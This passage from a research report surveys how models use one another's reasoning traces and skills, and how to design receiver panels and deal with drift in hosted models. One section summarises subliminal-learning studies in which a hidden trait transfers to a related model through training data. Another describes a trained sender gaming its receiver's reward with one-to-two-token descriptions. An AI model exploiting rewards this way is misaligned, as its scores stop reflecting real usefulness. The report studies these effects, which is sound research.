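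In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the very small Qwen3-0.6B partial traces on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The traces came from either the larger Qwen3-32B, from the same family, or the unrelated GPT-OSS-20B. Both senders raised the small model's accuracy, though traces seemed to transfer better within the family. Even the first 20% of a trace made a clear difference.

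The two senders differed in ways other than family, including how they write and how well they solve the problems. The Qwen models were also unusually closely related, because the Qwen team trained its small Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of larger ones. The result is better evidence that traces can help a receiver from another family than of how much more they help one from the same family.

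### Five models reading one another's traces

A broader comparison comes from Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*. Five models answered 100 medical calculation questions with an empty reasoning section, with their own trace, and with each of the other models' traces. Another model, o4-mini, first removed any sentence that stated the answer. The table gives accuracy with traces from the three strongest senders:

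| Receiver | Qwen-based | No trace | GPT-OSS-20B's trace | QwQ-32B's trace | DAPO-Qwen-32B's trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 10% | 26% | 34% | 31% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Yes | 18% | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 36% | 40% | 38% (own) | 40% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Yes | 38% | 44% | 37% | 41% (own) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 45% | 43% (own) | 39% | 39% |

Pal and colleagues' results allow a rough check for family effects, although they did not set out to measure them. Of their five models, only GPT-OSS lacks a Qwen base. The two small Qwen-based receivers averaged 35% with GPT-OSS's traces and 35.5% with those of either large Qwen-based sender. The smallest model did better with traces from the Qwen-based senders, while OpenThinker did better with GPT-OSS's. Each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so there could still be a modest family effect,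 but a large one that applied to every receiver would probably have shown up.

The sender's ability mattered more than whether it was related to the receiver. Traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 45% to 24%, and they also hurt QwQ and DAPO, which are related to Nemotron.

Pal and colleagues mainly studied whether a shared trace leads different models to the same answer, right or wrong. On the medical questions, agreement rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. Traces written jointly by several models produced the most agreement. Two models, such as QwQ and DAPO, each proposed short candidate sentences, a third model added to the trace the candidate it rated least surprising, and the process repeated. This worked best when GPT-OSS chose between sentences from the other models. Selecting text that a model from another family can predict may remove some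 patterns specific to one family. However, the joint procedure hardly improved accuracy, which averaged 40% with the joint traces from QwQ and DAPO, compared with 37% and 38% with those models' separate traces.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to the medical questions also made traces produce more agreement, but it did not always make the receivers more accurate. The five receivers' average accuracy was 25% with Llama-3.2-3B's traces from before this training and 44% with its traces from after it. With traces from a small Qwen-based model, their accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%, though agreement rose from 11% to 39%. Training raised Llama's own accuracy from 12% to 45%, but the Qwen-based model's only from 11% to 18%. Llama, the more accurate sender after training, was therefore more useful to the receivers, even though most of them were Qwen-based.

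### A larger relative in debate

The debate experiments of Nilayam and colleagues included one related pair, in which Qwen-7B received help from Qwen-72B on hard mathematics problems. The closest comparison is the earlier result for Gemma-3-12B, with the same receiver and problems:

| Sender | Sender's advantage (points) | Reception | 95% interval for reception | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
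| Qwen-72B | 7.1 | 52.2% | 38.5% to 65.8% | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1 | 62.2% | 50.0% to 73.7% | 7.9 |

Reception, the chance that the receiver corrects a wrong answer when the sender was right, was 10 points lower with the sender from the same family. The intervals overlap so much that Nilayam and colleagues saw no clear difference between families. The results show no sign that Qwen-7B made better use of reasoning from the related model.

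The gain with Qwen-72B was less than half the gain with Gemma, and shared errors may be part of the reason. Qwen-72B's reception figure is based on 180 cases in which it was right and the receiver was wrong. If these cases cover both receivers in each panel, they are about 28% of the receivers' failures. Gemma's repair rate of 25% and reception of 62% imply that it solved about 38% of the receivers' failures, assuming that the receivers rarely corrected themselves when Gemma was also wrong. Gemma was only 2 points more accurate than Qwen-72B overall, so the larger Qwen seems to have shared more failures with the smaller one than Gemma did. This rough calculation covers only one pair of senders, but it shows how a related sender could produce a smaller gain without being harder to understand.

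Related senders might also do more harm when they are wrong. In another of Nilayam and colleagues' tests, Gemma receivers debated a sender told to defend a wrong answer. Another copy of Gemma raised the harm rate by 8.5 points as the sender, compared with 2.7 for Qwen-7B. However, Gemma was also almost 11 points more accurate than Qwen-7B on these questions, so it may simply have argued better.

### Predicting a model instead of solving a problem

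A reasoning trace can contain information about the problem and about the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth (2026) separated the two with a prediction task in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage, with or without the model's reasoning on the first question.

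Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points. When GPT-5-mini used the same reasoning to predict the other two models, accuracy rose by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to other models, and the remaining 5.8 points suggest that the reasoning also contained information specific to Llama.

As in forward simulation, the receiver had to predict a model's actual answer rather than solve a problem. The receiver was always GPT-5-mini, which belongs to none of the three families, while the model whose answers it had to predict varied. The 5.8-point gap shows that traces carry model-specific information, which a related receiver might be able to use. Because no Llama model was tested as a receiver, the gap doesn't estimate how much more one would gain from Llama's reasoning.

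### Traits that pass through training data

Striking evidence of a family effect comes from training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love a particular animal and had it generate number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers often came to prefer the same animal, although the data never mentioned it. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. Text can evidently contain patterns that are meaningless to most readers but change a closely related model trained on them.

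Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small adjustment to them. The size of that adjustment, called its rank, strongly affected the result. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while very low or high ranks weakened the transfer. Training all of the model's weights eliminated the effect.

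The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before training, Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as which animal it liked best. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, 19.9% when the system prompt called the model ChatGPT, and 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

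These experiments are most relevant to tests that train a receiver on artefacts. A related receiver might pick up the sender's habits where an unrelated one would not, and those habits could raise or lower its score. This form of subliminal learning cannot occur when the artefact is only in the prompt.

### Comparing families in a table

The most direct control is to have senders from two families write artefacts for receivers from both. Suppose the gains, in percentage points, are:

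| | Receiver from family A | Receiver from family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender from family A | 16 | 9 |
| Sender from family B | 11 | 10 |

Receiver A gains more from its relative, but it also gains more from the unrelated sender than receiver B does. To remove such general differences, the experimenter compares the two same-family gains with the two cross-family gains:

family effect = ½ × [(16 + 10) − (9 + 11)] = 3 points

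A sender that writes better artefacts for everyone raises one same-family gain and one cross-family gain equally, so its advantage cancels out. The same is true of a receiver that benefits more from any help. For Pal and colleagues' results, the formula gives an effect of 0.5 points for GPT-OSS and DAPO and 1 point for GPT-OSS and QwQ. The same-family figures in these results come from models reading their own traces, which should be the text most familiar to them.

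The estimate is noisy. If each of the four gains has an independent standard error of 3 points, the family effect also has a standard error of 3 points, so the 3-point effect in the example could easily be chance. Each family also needs several models, because with only one per family, a family effect looks the same as a quirk of the two particular models. The result can also be distorted if one receiver has more room to improve than the other.

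The net effect may also be zero because familiar text raises the gain and shared errors lower it by the same amount. If the artefact leads to an answer that can be marked, the experimenter can separate these effects by counting how many of the receiver's failures the sender solved, then calculating reception on those tasks alone. Shared errors reduce the count, and familiar text should raise reception.

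### Leaving the sender's family out

Another control is to score each sender only with receivers from other families. This prevents a sender from scoring higher because it shares a family with the receiver, but it gives different senders different receivers. Suppose Qwen, Llama and Gemma receivers gain 15, 5 and 10 points from any artefact, whichever model wrote it. A Qwen sender, scored with the Llama and Gemma receivers, averages 7.5 points, while a Llama sender, scored with the Qwen and Gemma receivers, averages 12.5. The artefacts are equally good, and the difference comes from the choice of receivers. To compare these two senders fairly, the experimenter should leave out both families and use only the Gemma receiver.

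Excluding the sender's family by name can also miss similar models from other companies. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Across families, judges also tended to give higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The study tested how models judge answers, not how they use artefacts.

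Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so shared errors may be a growing problem. Measuring error overlap directly is therefore useful alongside family labels, though CAPA, their measure of overlap, works only on questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

Excluding receivers from the sender's family can also remove evidence that an experimenter needs. If a company wants a small Qwen model to use a large Qwen model's traces, the small model is the right receiver, and any advantage from sharing a family is a real benefit to the company.

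### Paraphrasing the artefacts

An experimenter can test whether a related receiver's advantage comes from familiar wording by having a model from a third family paraphrase every artefact. The related and unrelated receivers then attempt the tasks with each version. If the paraphrase lowers the related receiver's gain by 7 points and the unrelated receiver's by 4, the extra 3 points suggest that the original wording favoured the related receiver. The unrelated receiver's 4-point drop suggests that the paraphrase also lost something useful.

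That loss can be large. Hong and Roth tested short explanations that identified the sentence that most influenced a model's answer. When a fixed template quoted the sentence, the explanation improved predictions about Llama by 16.9 points. The improvement was only 1.7 points when GPT-4o-mini turned the same evidence into a single fluent sentence, under instructions to be concise and add no information.

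A paraphraser may also fix the sender's mistakes, fill in missing steps or introduce the style of its own model family. Checking a sample of paraphrases against the originals can catch added or missing content. Even a perfect paraphrase leaves shared errors in place, such as a theorem that the sender and receiver both misunderstand.

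## Choosing a panel of receivers and combining their scores

The choice of models for a receiver panel depends on what the scores are for. If a company knows which model will read its artefacts, it should test on that model, with the same prompt and harness as in real use. The model's quirks are then part of what the company needs to measure, and results from other receivers add little.

Testing whether an artefact helps language models in general requires receivers of varying capability from several model families, preferably not the senders' own. For example, receivers that score about 20%, 50% and 80% on the chosen tasks without the artefact would show whether the gain shrinks for the weakest or strongest. Testing whether weaker models can follow an artefact requires weak receivers, because a strong one might solve the problem on its own.

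### Testing the receivers first

A short pilot can show which candidates are sensitive enough to include. On tasks that the main experiment will not use, the experimenter runs each candidate under three conditions:

- without any artefact, which gives its baseline accuracy
- with an artefact known to be good, such as a worked solution that an expert has checked, with the final answer removed
- with an irrelevant artefact of the same length and format, such as a worked solution to a different problem.

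If a receiver does no better with the good artefact than with the irrelevant one, it is unlikely to separate artefacts that differ less in quality. The irrelevant artefact is a useful control because it shows the same answer format and takes up as much of the prompt as the good one. The receiver's score alone is still necessary as a baseline, because the irrelevant artefact can distract the receiver and lower its score. If a receiver scores 50% alone, 50% with the good artefact and 40% with the irrelevant one, the good artefact has not helped it.

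Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one candidate solves 20 only with the good artefact and 8 only with the irrelevant one. The difference is 12 points, with a standard error of about 5, so this receiver is probably sensitive enough. If the counts for another candidate are 11 and 8, the difference is 3 points with a standard error of 4.3, so the true difference could still be as large as 11 points. The experimenter should run more tasks before dropping this second candidate.

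Dropping receivers also narrows the claim, because the remaining panel represents only models that can use this kind of help. A published result should therefore list the excluded receivers and their baselines. A model that will read the artefacts in practice should stay in the panel even if it fails, because its failure is a result worth reporting.

A pilot can also expose technical faults. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied judges (models that grade other models' answers). The service Anand used to access the models returned stored copies of earlier responses in 99.8% of repeat runs, so the judges seemed to have no random variation. Some reasoning models also returned empty answers because the length limit was too low, which removed a judge from the panel without warning.

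### What each way of combining scores hides

Suppose three artefacts produce these gains, in percentage points, with four receivers:

| Artefact | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 | Receiver 4 | Mean gain | Mean rank | Worst gain | Receivers helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +27 | +1 | −5 | +1 | 6 | 2.25 | −5 | 3 of 4 |
| B | +8 | +7 | +8 | −3 | 5 | 1.75 | −3 | 3 of 4 |
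| C | +3 | +3 | +4 | +2 | 3 | 2.0 | +2 | 4 of 4 |

A has the highest mean gain, although it barely helps two receivers and harms another. Its lead comes from a single receiver, which may have had the most room to improve. Averaging normalised gains would reduce that receiver's influence, but a receiver already near the maximum score could then dominate the average.

B has the best mean rank. Ranking gives every receiver equal influence but discards the size of the differences, and the result depends on which other artefacts are compared. Adding a fourth artefact that has no effect on any receiver worsens B's mean rank from 1.75 to 2.0, equal to C's, although the gains from B and C have not changed.

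C has the best worst case. Choosing by worst case suits an artefact that will go to many unknown models, but it ignores that B adds at least twice as much as C for three of the four receivers. The worst-case score also tends to fall as the panel grows, because more noisy measurements make an unusually low one more likely. If every receiver's true gain is 5 points and each measurement has a standard error of 3, the lowest measured gain averages 2.5 points with three receivers and 0.4 with ten.

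C also helps the largest share of receivers. That share is easy to understand, but it treats a gain of 1 point the same as a gain of 27. A useless artefact will also seem to help about half the panel by chance. Counting only gains of more than two standard errors avoids most of these false successes.

Averages in published studies hide similar differences. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of writing skills in 36 settings, covering three models, two harnesses and six benchmarks. The paper's own method scored highest in all 36, so it comes first under any of these rules. Two competing methods, SkillOpt-lite and EvoSkill, each improved on the agent without skills by an average of 4.3 points. But with MiniMax-M3 in the Codex harness, SkillOpt-lite gained 5.0 points and EvoSkill 3.7, while with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same harness,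 EvoSkill gained 4.1 and SkillOpt-lite 3.2.

### Weighting receivers by expected use

When the experimenter knows roughly how often each receiver will use an artefact, the mean can reflect that. In the earlier example of a crossover, the terse expert note added 2 points for the weak receiver and 8 for the strong one, while the step-by-step guide added 15 and 3. If a share w of the tasks goes to the strong receiver, the average gains are

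note: 2(1 − w) + 8w = 2 + 6w

guide: 15(1 − w) + 3w = 15 − 12w

The note is better only when 18w is greater than 13, which means w is above about 0.72. A company that sends 80% of its tasks to the strong receiver would do better with the note, which would add 6.8 points on average, compared with 5.4 for the guide.

Giving each receiver its own text would raise the average gain to 15 − 7w, which is about 10 points at w = 0.72, compared with 6.3 points for either text alone. Publishing each receiver's gain separately lets readers apply their own weights or decide that they need two versions.

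### How many receivers a panel needs

The more receivers disagree about artefacts, the more of them a panel needs. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 to study the reliability of tests, divides the variance in scores according to its sources. When every receiver attempts every task with every artefact, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + artefact + receiver + task + artefact × receiver + artefact × task + receiver × task + remainder

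The artefact term is how much better or worse than average an artefact is across all receivers and tasks. The artefact × receiver term is how much better or worse it is for one receiver than the other terms predict, so this term produces crossovers. The remainder includes random variation between runs.

Let V with a subscript stand for the variance of each term, and let the panel have R receivers and T tasks. The reliability of the artefacts' average scores is

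reliability = V_artefact / [V_artefact + V_artefact×receiver/R + V_artefact×task/T + V_remainder/(R × T)]

Reliability is roughly the expected correlation between the scores from two panels of the same size, each with its own randomly chosen receivers and tasks. The formula omits the receiver and task terms because they raise or lower every artefact's score equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged. These terms do matter when estimating the size of a gain for models in general.

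Suppose the artefact variance is 4, the artefact-by-receiver variance is 6, and there are so many tasks that task noise is negligible:

| Receivers | Calculation | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4/(4 + 6) | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4/(4 + 2) | 0.67 |
| 6 | 4/(4 + 1) | 0.80 |

With one receiver, adding tasks cannot raise reliability above 0.40, because only adding receivers can average out the artefact-by-receiver variance. Anand measured the equivalent limit for judges, using nine that scored answers from 42 systems from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.60 however many questions it graded. The limit rose to 0.80 when only the six current models were used as judges. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the pool of judges or receivers it was measured on.

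When the number of runs is limited, adding receivers means using fewer tasks. Suppose each task scores 0 or 100, the artefact-by-task variance is 200 and the residual variance is 1,000. With 600 runs per artefact, one receiver on 600 tasks gives a reliability of 0.33. Three receivers on 200 tasks give 0.46, as do six receivers on 100 tasks. Four receivers on 150 tasks give slightly more, 0.47.

Repeating runs with the same receiver helps much less. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data for three language models and four wordings of a grading prompt. Repeated ratings from one model with one wording agreed closely (0.93), but the reliability of a single rating across models and wordings was only 0.74. Averaging five repeats raised it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings, from two models with two wordings each, raised it to 0.88. The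 same reasoning applies to receivers and the wording of their prompts.

### Estimating the variances

An experimenter needs at least two receivers to estimate the artefact-by-receiver variance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about using a single judge with a single prompt, because the judge's errors then cannot be separated from real differences between the responses it grades.

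The average correlation between two receivers' scores estimates the reliability of one receiver, so published correlations give a rough idea of how many receivers are enough. The three small receivers that Roytburg and colleagues used for partial traces had an average correlation of 0.86, which implies a reliability of about 0.95 for all three together on the same tasks. For complete traces, Aggarwal and colleagues found a τ of 0.13, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.2. At that level, a panel would need about 16 receivers to reach a reliability of 0.80.

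Reliability also depends on which artefacts are compared. Tang and colleagues' spreadsheet test compared three sets of skills using five receivers. The estimated artefact variance is about 298 and the artefact-by-receiver variance, including noise, is about 112, so one receiver has a reliability of 0.73. But that figure is due almost entirely to the 4B model's very poor skills. For the other two sets alone, the estimated artefact variance is zero, so we can't tell which is better in general even from all five receivers' scores.

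If only the receivers on the panel will use the artefacts, their disagreements are part of what the experimenter wants to measure, not error. Treating the artefact-by-receiver variance this way raises the reliability of the three-receiver panel in the example from 0.67 to 1, but the higher figure applies only to those three receivers.

### Why related receivers count for less than their number

The formula assumes that each receiver departs from the general ranking in its own way. Related receivers may depart from it in the same way, so averaging them removes less of the error. If the departures of n receivers have an average correlation c, the panel is worth only

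effective number of receivers = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

When c is 0.5, six receivers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and the reliability in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.53. If the six come from three unrelated families, two from each, and the correlation is 0.5 within a family and zero between families, they are worth four independent ones, and the reliability is 0.73.

Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed. A single-family panel can look more reliable than a mixed one, because a reliability estimate based only on the scores counts the judges' shared preferences as real differences in quality.

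A score can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. In a simulation, Kishore gave every model a bias towards longer responses, and neither the models' reliability nor their agreement with human raters revealed it. Answer leakage could also bias a whole panel of receivers without these checks revealing it.

### Exchanging skills among four models

In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models each write skills (short programs that combined several tool calls) on eight hard tasks, then gave every set of skills to all four models. This design lets researchers compare how much the results vary with the sender and with the receiver.

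With Claude's skills, all four models completed every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens than without skills. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase. Models did not always benefit much from their own skills, since Gemini's skills cut Claude's token use by 69% but Gemini's own by only 15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the sender's quality matters more than the receiver's capability.

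The results support that conclusion for the best and worst senders, at least on these tasks. But there were only eight tasks, and the models seem to have written the skills while solving them, so it is unclear how well the skills would work on new ones. Token savings also don't show gains in accuracy, because a skill can save a receiver many tokens on a task it would have completed anyway.

### Agreement when nobody knows the answer

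A panel can also be useful without an answer key. Cheng and colleagues tested whether agreement among receivers could show when a partial trace already contained enough reasoning. While revealing each trace piece by piece, they stopped when all the receivers gave the same answer, either once or after two consecutive pieces. The table gives the results on the AIME mathematics problems when receivers had to answer at once. Accuracy is in percentage points relative to the sender's own, and the share of the trace used is in brackets:

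| Receivers | Agreement once | Agreement twice in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −27.0 (51%) | −5.7 (74%) |
| 3 | −16.5 (63%) | −0.8 (79%) |
| 4 | −11.9 (68%) | +1.5 (82%) |

Larger panels were more accurate, but requiring the agreement to last improved accuracy more. Two receivers that agreed twice were more accurate than four that agreed once, though they needed slightly more of the trace. With four receivers, 92% of repeated agreements came after the trace had stated the correct answer, compared with 67% of single agreements. Agreement is not a safe substitute for checking accuracy, because receivers that read the same misleading partial trace can easily agree on a wrong answer.

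### Receivers as a training reward

A receiver's success can also serve as a reward for training the sender. Ordinary reward models, which learn from people's preferences between texts, are a poor substitute. On 1,761 problems that all 12 senders had solved, Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.02) between reward-model scores and how much a trace helped a receiver.

A sender trained on one receiver can learn that receiver's quirks. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained a sender to describe objects in pictures so that a vision model could find them. Without a penalty for drifting from the sender's original way of writing, its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens. The reward rose, but performance in the wider evaluation fell. The paper also compared two vision models as receivers. One almost always failed with long descriptions, while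 the other did much better, so training on the first would probably teach a sender to be brief even for readers who need more detail.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of reward to reasoning traces. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and cut each of its traces at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. A smaller model with fixed weights, Qwen2.5-3B, then continued the trace, and the 7B model earned a reward if the continuation reached the right answer. The 7B model also earned a smaller reward for reaching the right answer itself.

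The sender's own accuracy on new problems was 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after ordinary training that rewarded only its own answers and their format. When Lee and colleagues took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the difference was larger, at 84.2% to 82.2%. The choice of receiver also affected the result:

| Receiver used in training | Sender's average accuracy | Accuracy of its most common answer in 64 attempts |
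| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0% | 84.2% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that stronger receivers give a more useful reward. The Llama result could also come from a difference in model family, since the sender was a Qwen model, and three receivers are too few to separate the two explanations. These figures measure how well the sender solves problems, not how useful its traces are to others. When Lee and colleagues tested the traces on a receiver, they found an improvement at every cut-off, but the receiver was the same Qwen2.5-3B that had supplied the reward. The improvement may therefore come partly from habits that help only that model.

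Training with several receivers may reduce the reward for such habits. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, rewarded a sender when three receivers from different families continued its partial traces to the same answer as its own, whether or not that answer was correct. A separate training step then improved the sender's accuracy. One of their tests adds a misleading or helpful hint to a question and, when the hint changes the sender's answer, checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. On a set of logic puzzles, the share of such cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint rose from 67.3% to 70.1%. It was 68.0% after training with three copies of the sender as receivers, and 68.5% with a single receiver drawn at random from the panel.

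These differences are small, and they concern how openly a model's reasoning reflects its reasons for an answer. They don't show whether the traces from the mixed panel would be more useful to a new receiver.

The best evidence on new receivers comes from Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*. They trained small models to write advice for a cheap receiver, using the receiver's results as the reward, and then gave the advice to receivers that had played no part in the training. Tax scores are percentages of correct calculations, and translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100:

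| Task | Receiver | Used in training | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax calculations | GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| Tax calculations | GPT-5.2 | No | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang | GPT-4o mini | Yes | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang | GPT-5 | No | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang | Claude 4.5 Haiku | No | 40.2 | 45.1 |

Other models, even those from another family, could clearly use some of the advice. On the tax calculations, the new receiver gained more than the one used in training, though the test had only 25 cases. The smaller gains in translation may partly reflect higher baselines, since a human expert scored only 51.6. On a task that required reviews of a particular length, the advice earned 0.94 out of 1 with the training receiver but 0.84 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Asawa and colleagues attribute such shortfalls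 to advice tailored to the training receiver.

The same risk exists when no model's weights change. *SkillAdam* (2026), for example, repeatedly revises a skill and uses an agent's task scores to decide which revisions to keep. In either case, the experimenter can hold out one receiver from an unrelated family and measure its gain before and after optimisation. If the gain rises from 10 to 20 points for the training receiver but only from 10 to 12 for the held-out one, most of the improvement may be specific to the training receiver. The two receivers need similar baseline scores, because a held-out receiver with little room to improve would produce the same pattern. Optimising a second artefact for the held-out receiver would show how much more it could have gained.

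## Repeating a measurement when the receiver is a hosted model that changes

Asawa and colleagues trained models to write advice for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI plans to shut both receivers down on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to test new advice on them through OpenAI's standard API. A hosted receiver can also change while its name stays the same, so a later measurement may show a different gain for reasons unrelated to the artefacts.

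### How a receiver changes under one name

Some model names are aliases that the provider can point at new weights. Google Cloud's auto-updated Gemini alias, for example, always points to the latest stable model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same updatable alias. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

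Settings can differ even when the weights are the same. Hosts choose a default temperature, which controls how randomly each token is picked, and they may penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest hosts make these choices differently and usually don't document them.

Faults can also alter a receiver. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X. That year, bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

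An open-weight model can differ from one host to another, because some hosts store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. They collected about 10 completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts, both from the endpoints and from Meta's published weights. Their test counts the positions where two completions have the same character, then checks whether completions from one source match each other more often than they match completions from the other. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights, some by as much as a different model would have.

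The risk is greater with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from, and 187 research papers that had used them. Of 24 endpoints from three of these services, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its responses. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. That leaves about 16 points of possible improvement through Google and 63 through the resellers, so a gain reported for "Gemini 2.5 Flash" could mean very different things.

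### Why identical requests can produce different answers

The same request often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest probability. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

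Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the rounding. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs.

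The lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed is not a substitute for this change, because the seed controls only deliberate random sampling.

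These differences can be large enough to affect a score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 30 problems of the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 runs, about the same as if a coin toss had decided each answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was 1.04 points. When the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation fell to zero on the AIME and 0.12 points on the larger set.

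Yuan and colleagues recommend either several runs at a non-zero temperature, reported with error bars, or a single run at temperature zero with 32-bit arithmetic. Users of a hosted receiver rarely control its arithmetic, so they need repeated runs. Averaging reduces the variation between runs, but it can't remove the effect of new weights or settings, because they alter every later run.

### Where a change enters the score

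Suppose a receiver solved 60% of a set of tasks alone and 72% with an artefact, a gain of 12 points. Months later, a receiver with the same name solves 78% of the same tasks with a new artefact. A fresh baseline run gives 70%, so the new artefact's gain is 8 points. Using the old baseline would give a gain of 18 points, 10 of which came from a change in the receiver.

The new artefact may now look worse than the old one because it adds 8 points rather than 12, but the receiver's headroom has also shrunk, from 40 points to 30. If we ignore harm, the old artefact repaired 12 of every 40 failures, or 30%. At that rate it would now add 9 points and bring the score to 79%, almost the same as the new artefact's 78%.

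That calculation assumes that the receiver still uses the old artefact as well as it did before. A baseline run can't test this assumption, because the receiver sees no artefact in it. The experimenter has to give the old artefact, unchanged, to the current receiver. It then serves as an anchor artefact, and its new score could be any of these:

| Anchor's score now | Anchor's gain now | Anchor's repair rate now | New artefact compared with the anchor |
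| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79% | 9 points | 30%, as before | 1 point worse |
| 73% | 3 points | 10% | 5 points better |
| 85% | 15 points | 50% | 7 points worse |

In every row the fresh baseline is 70% and the new artefact gains 8 points, so only the anchor's score shows whether the new artefact is an improvement. The experimenter also needs enough tasks to detect an improvement. On 100 tasks, an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of 4.3 points, so 73% and 79% would be hard to tell apart. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 1.4 points.

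A single anchor can mislead if its text has entered the receiver's training data. Many skills are public, so future models could easily train on some of them. A receiver that has already learned what a skill teaches will have a higher baseline and gain little from reading it, even though the skill hasn't changed and the receiver may be as good as ever at using other artefacts.

An experimenter can check for this by keeping some anchors, and the tasks they cover, unpublished. If a published anchor's gain falls from 12 points to 2 while a similar unpublished anchor's gain stays near 12, the receiver has probably learned the published one. If both fall by a similar amount, the receiver has probably become worse at using help or has less room to improve.

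It also helps to include anchors of different quality and an irrelevant text as a control. If the update reorders the genuine anchors by more than noise would explain, it has produced a crossover, and no single correction can make the old and new gains comparable.

### The same instruction in March and June 2023

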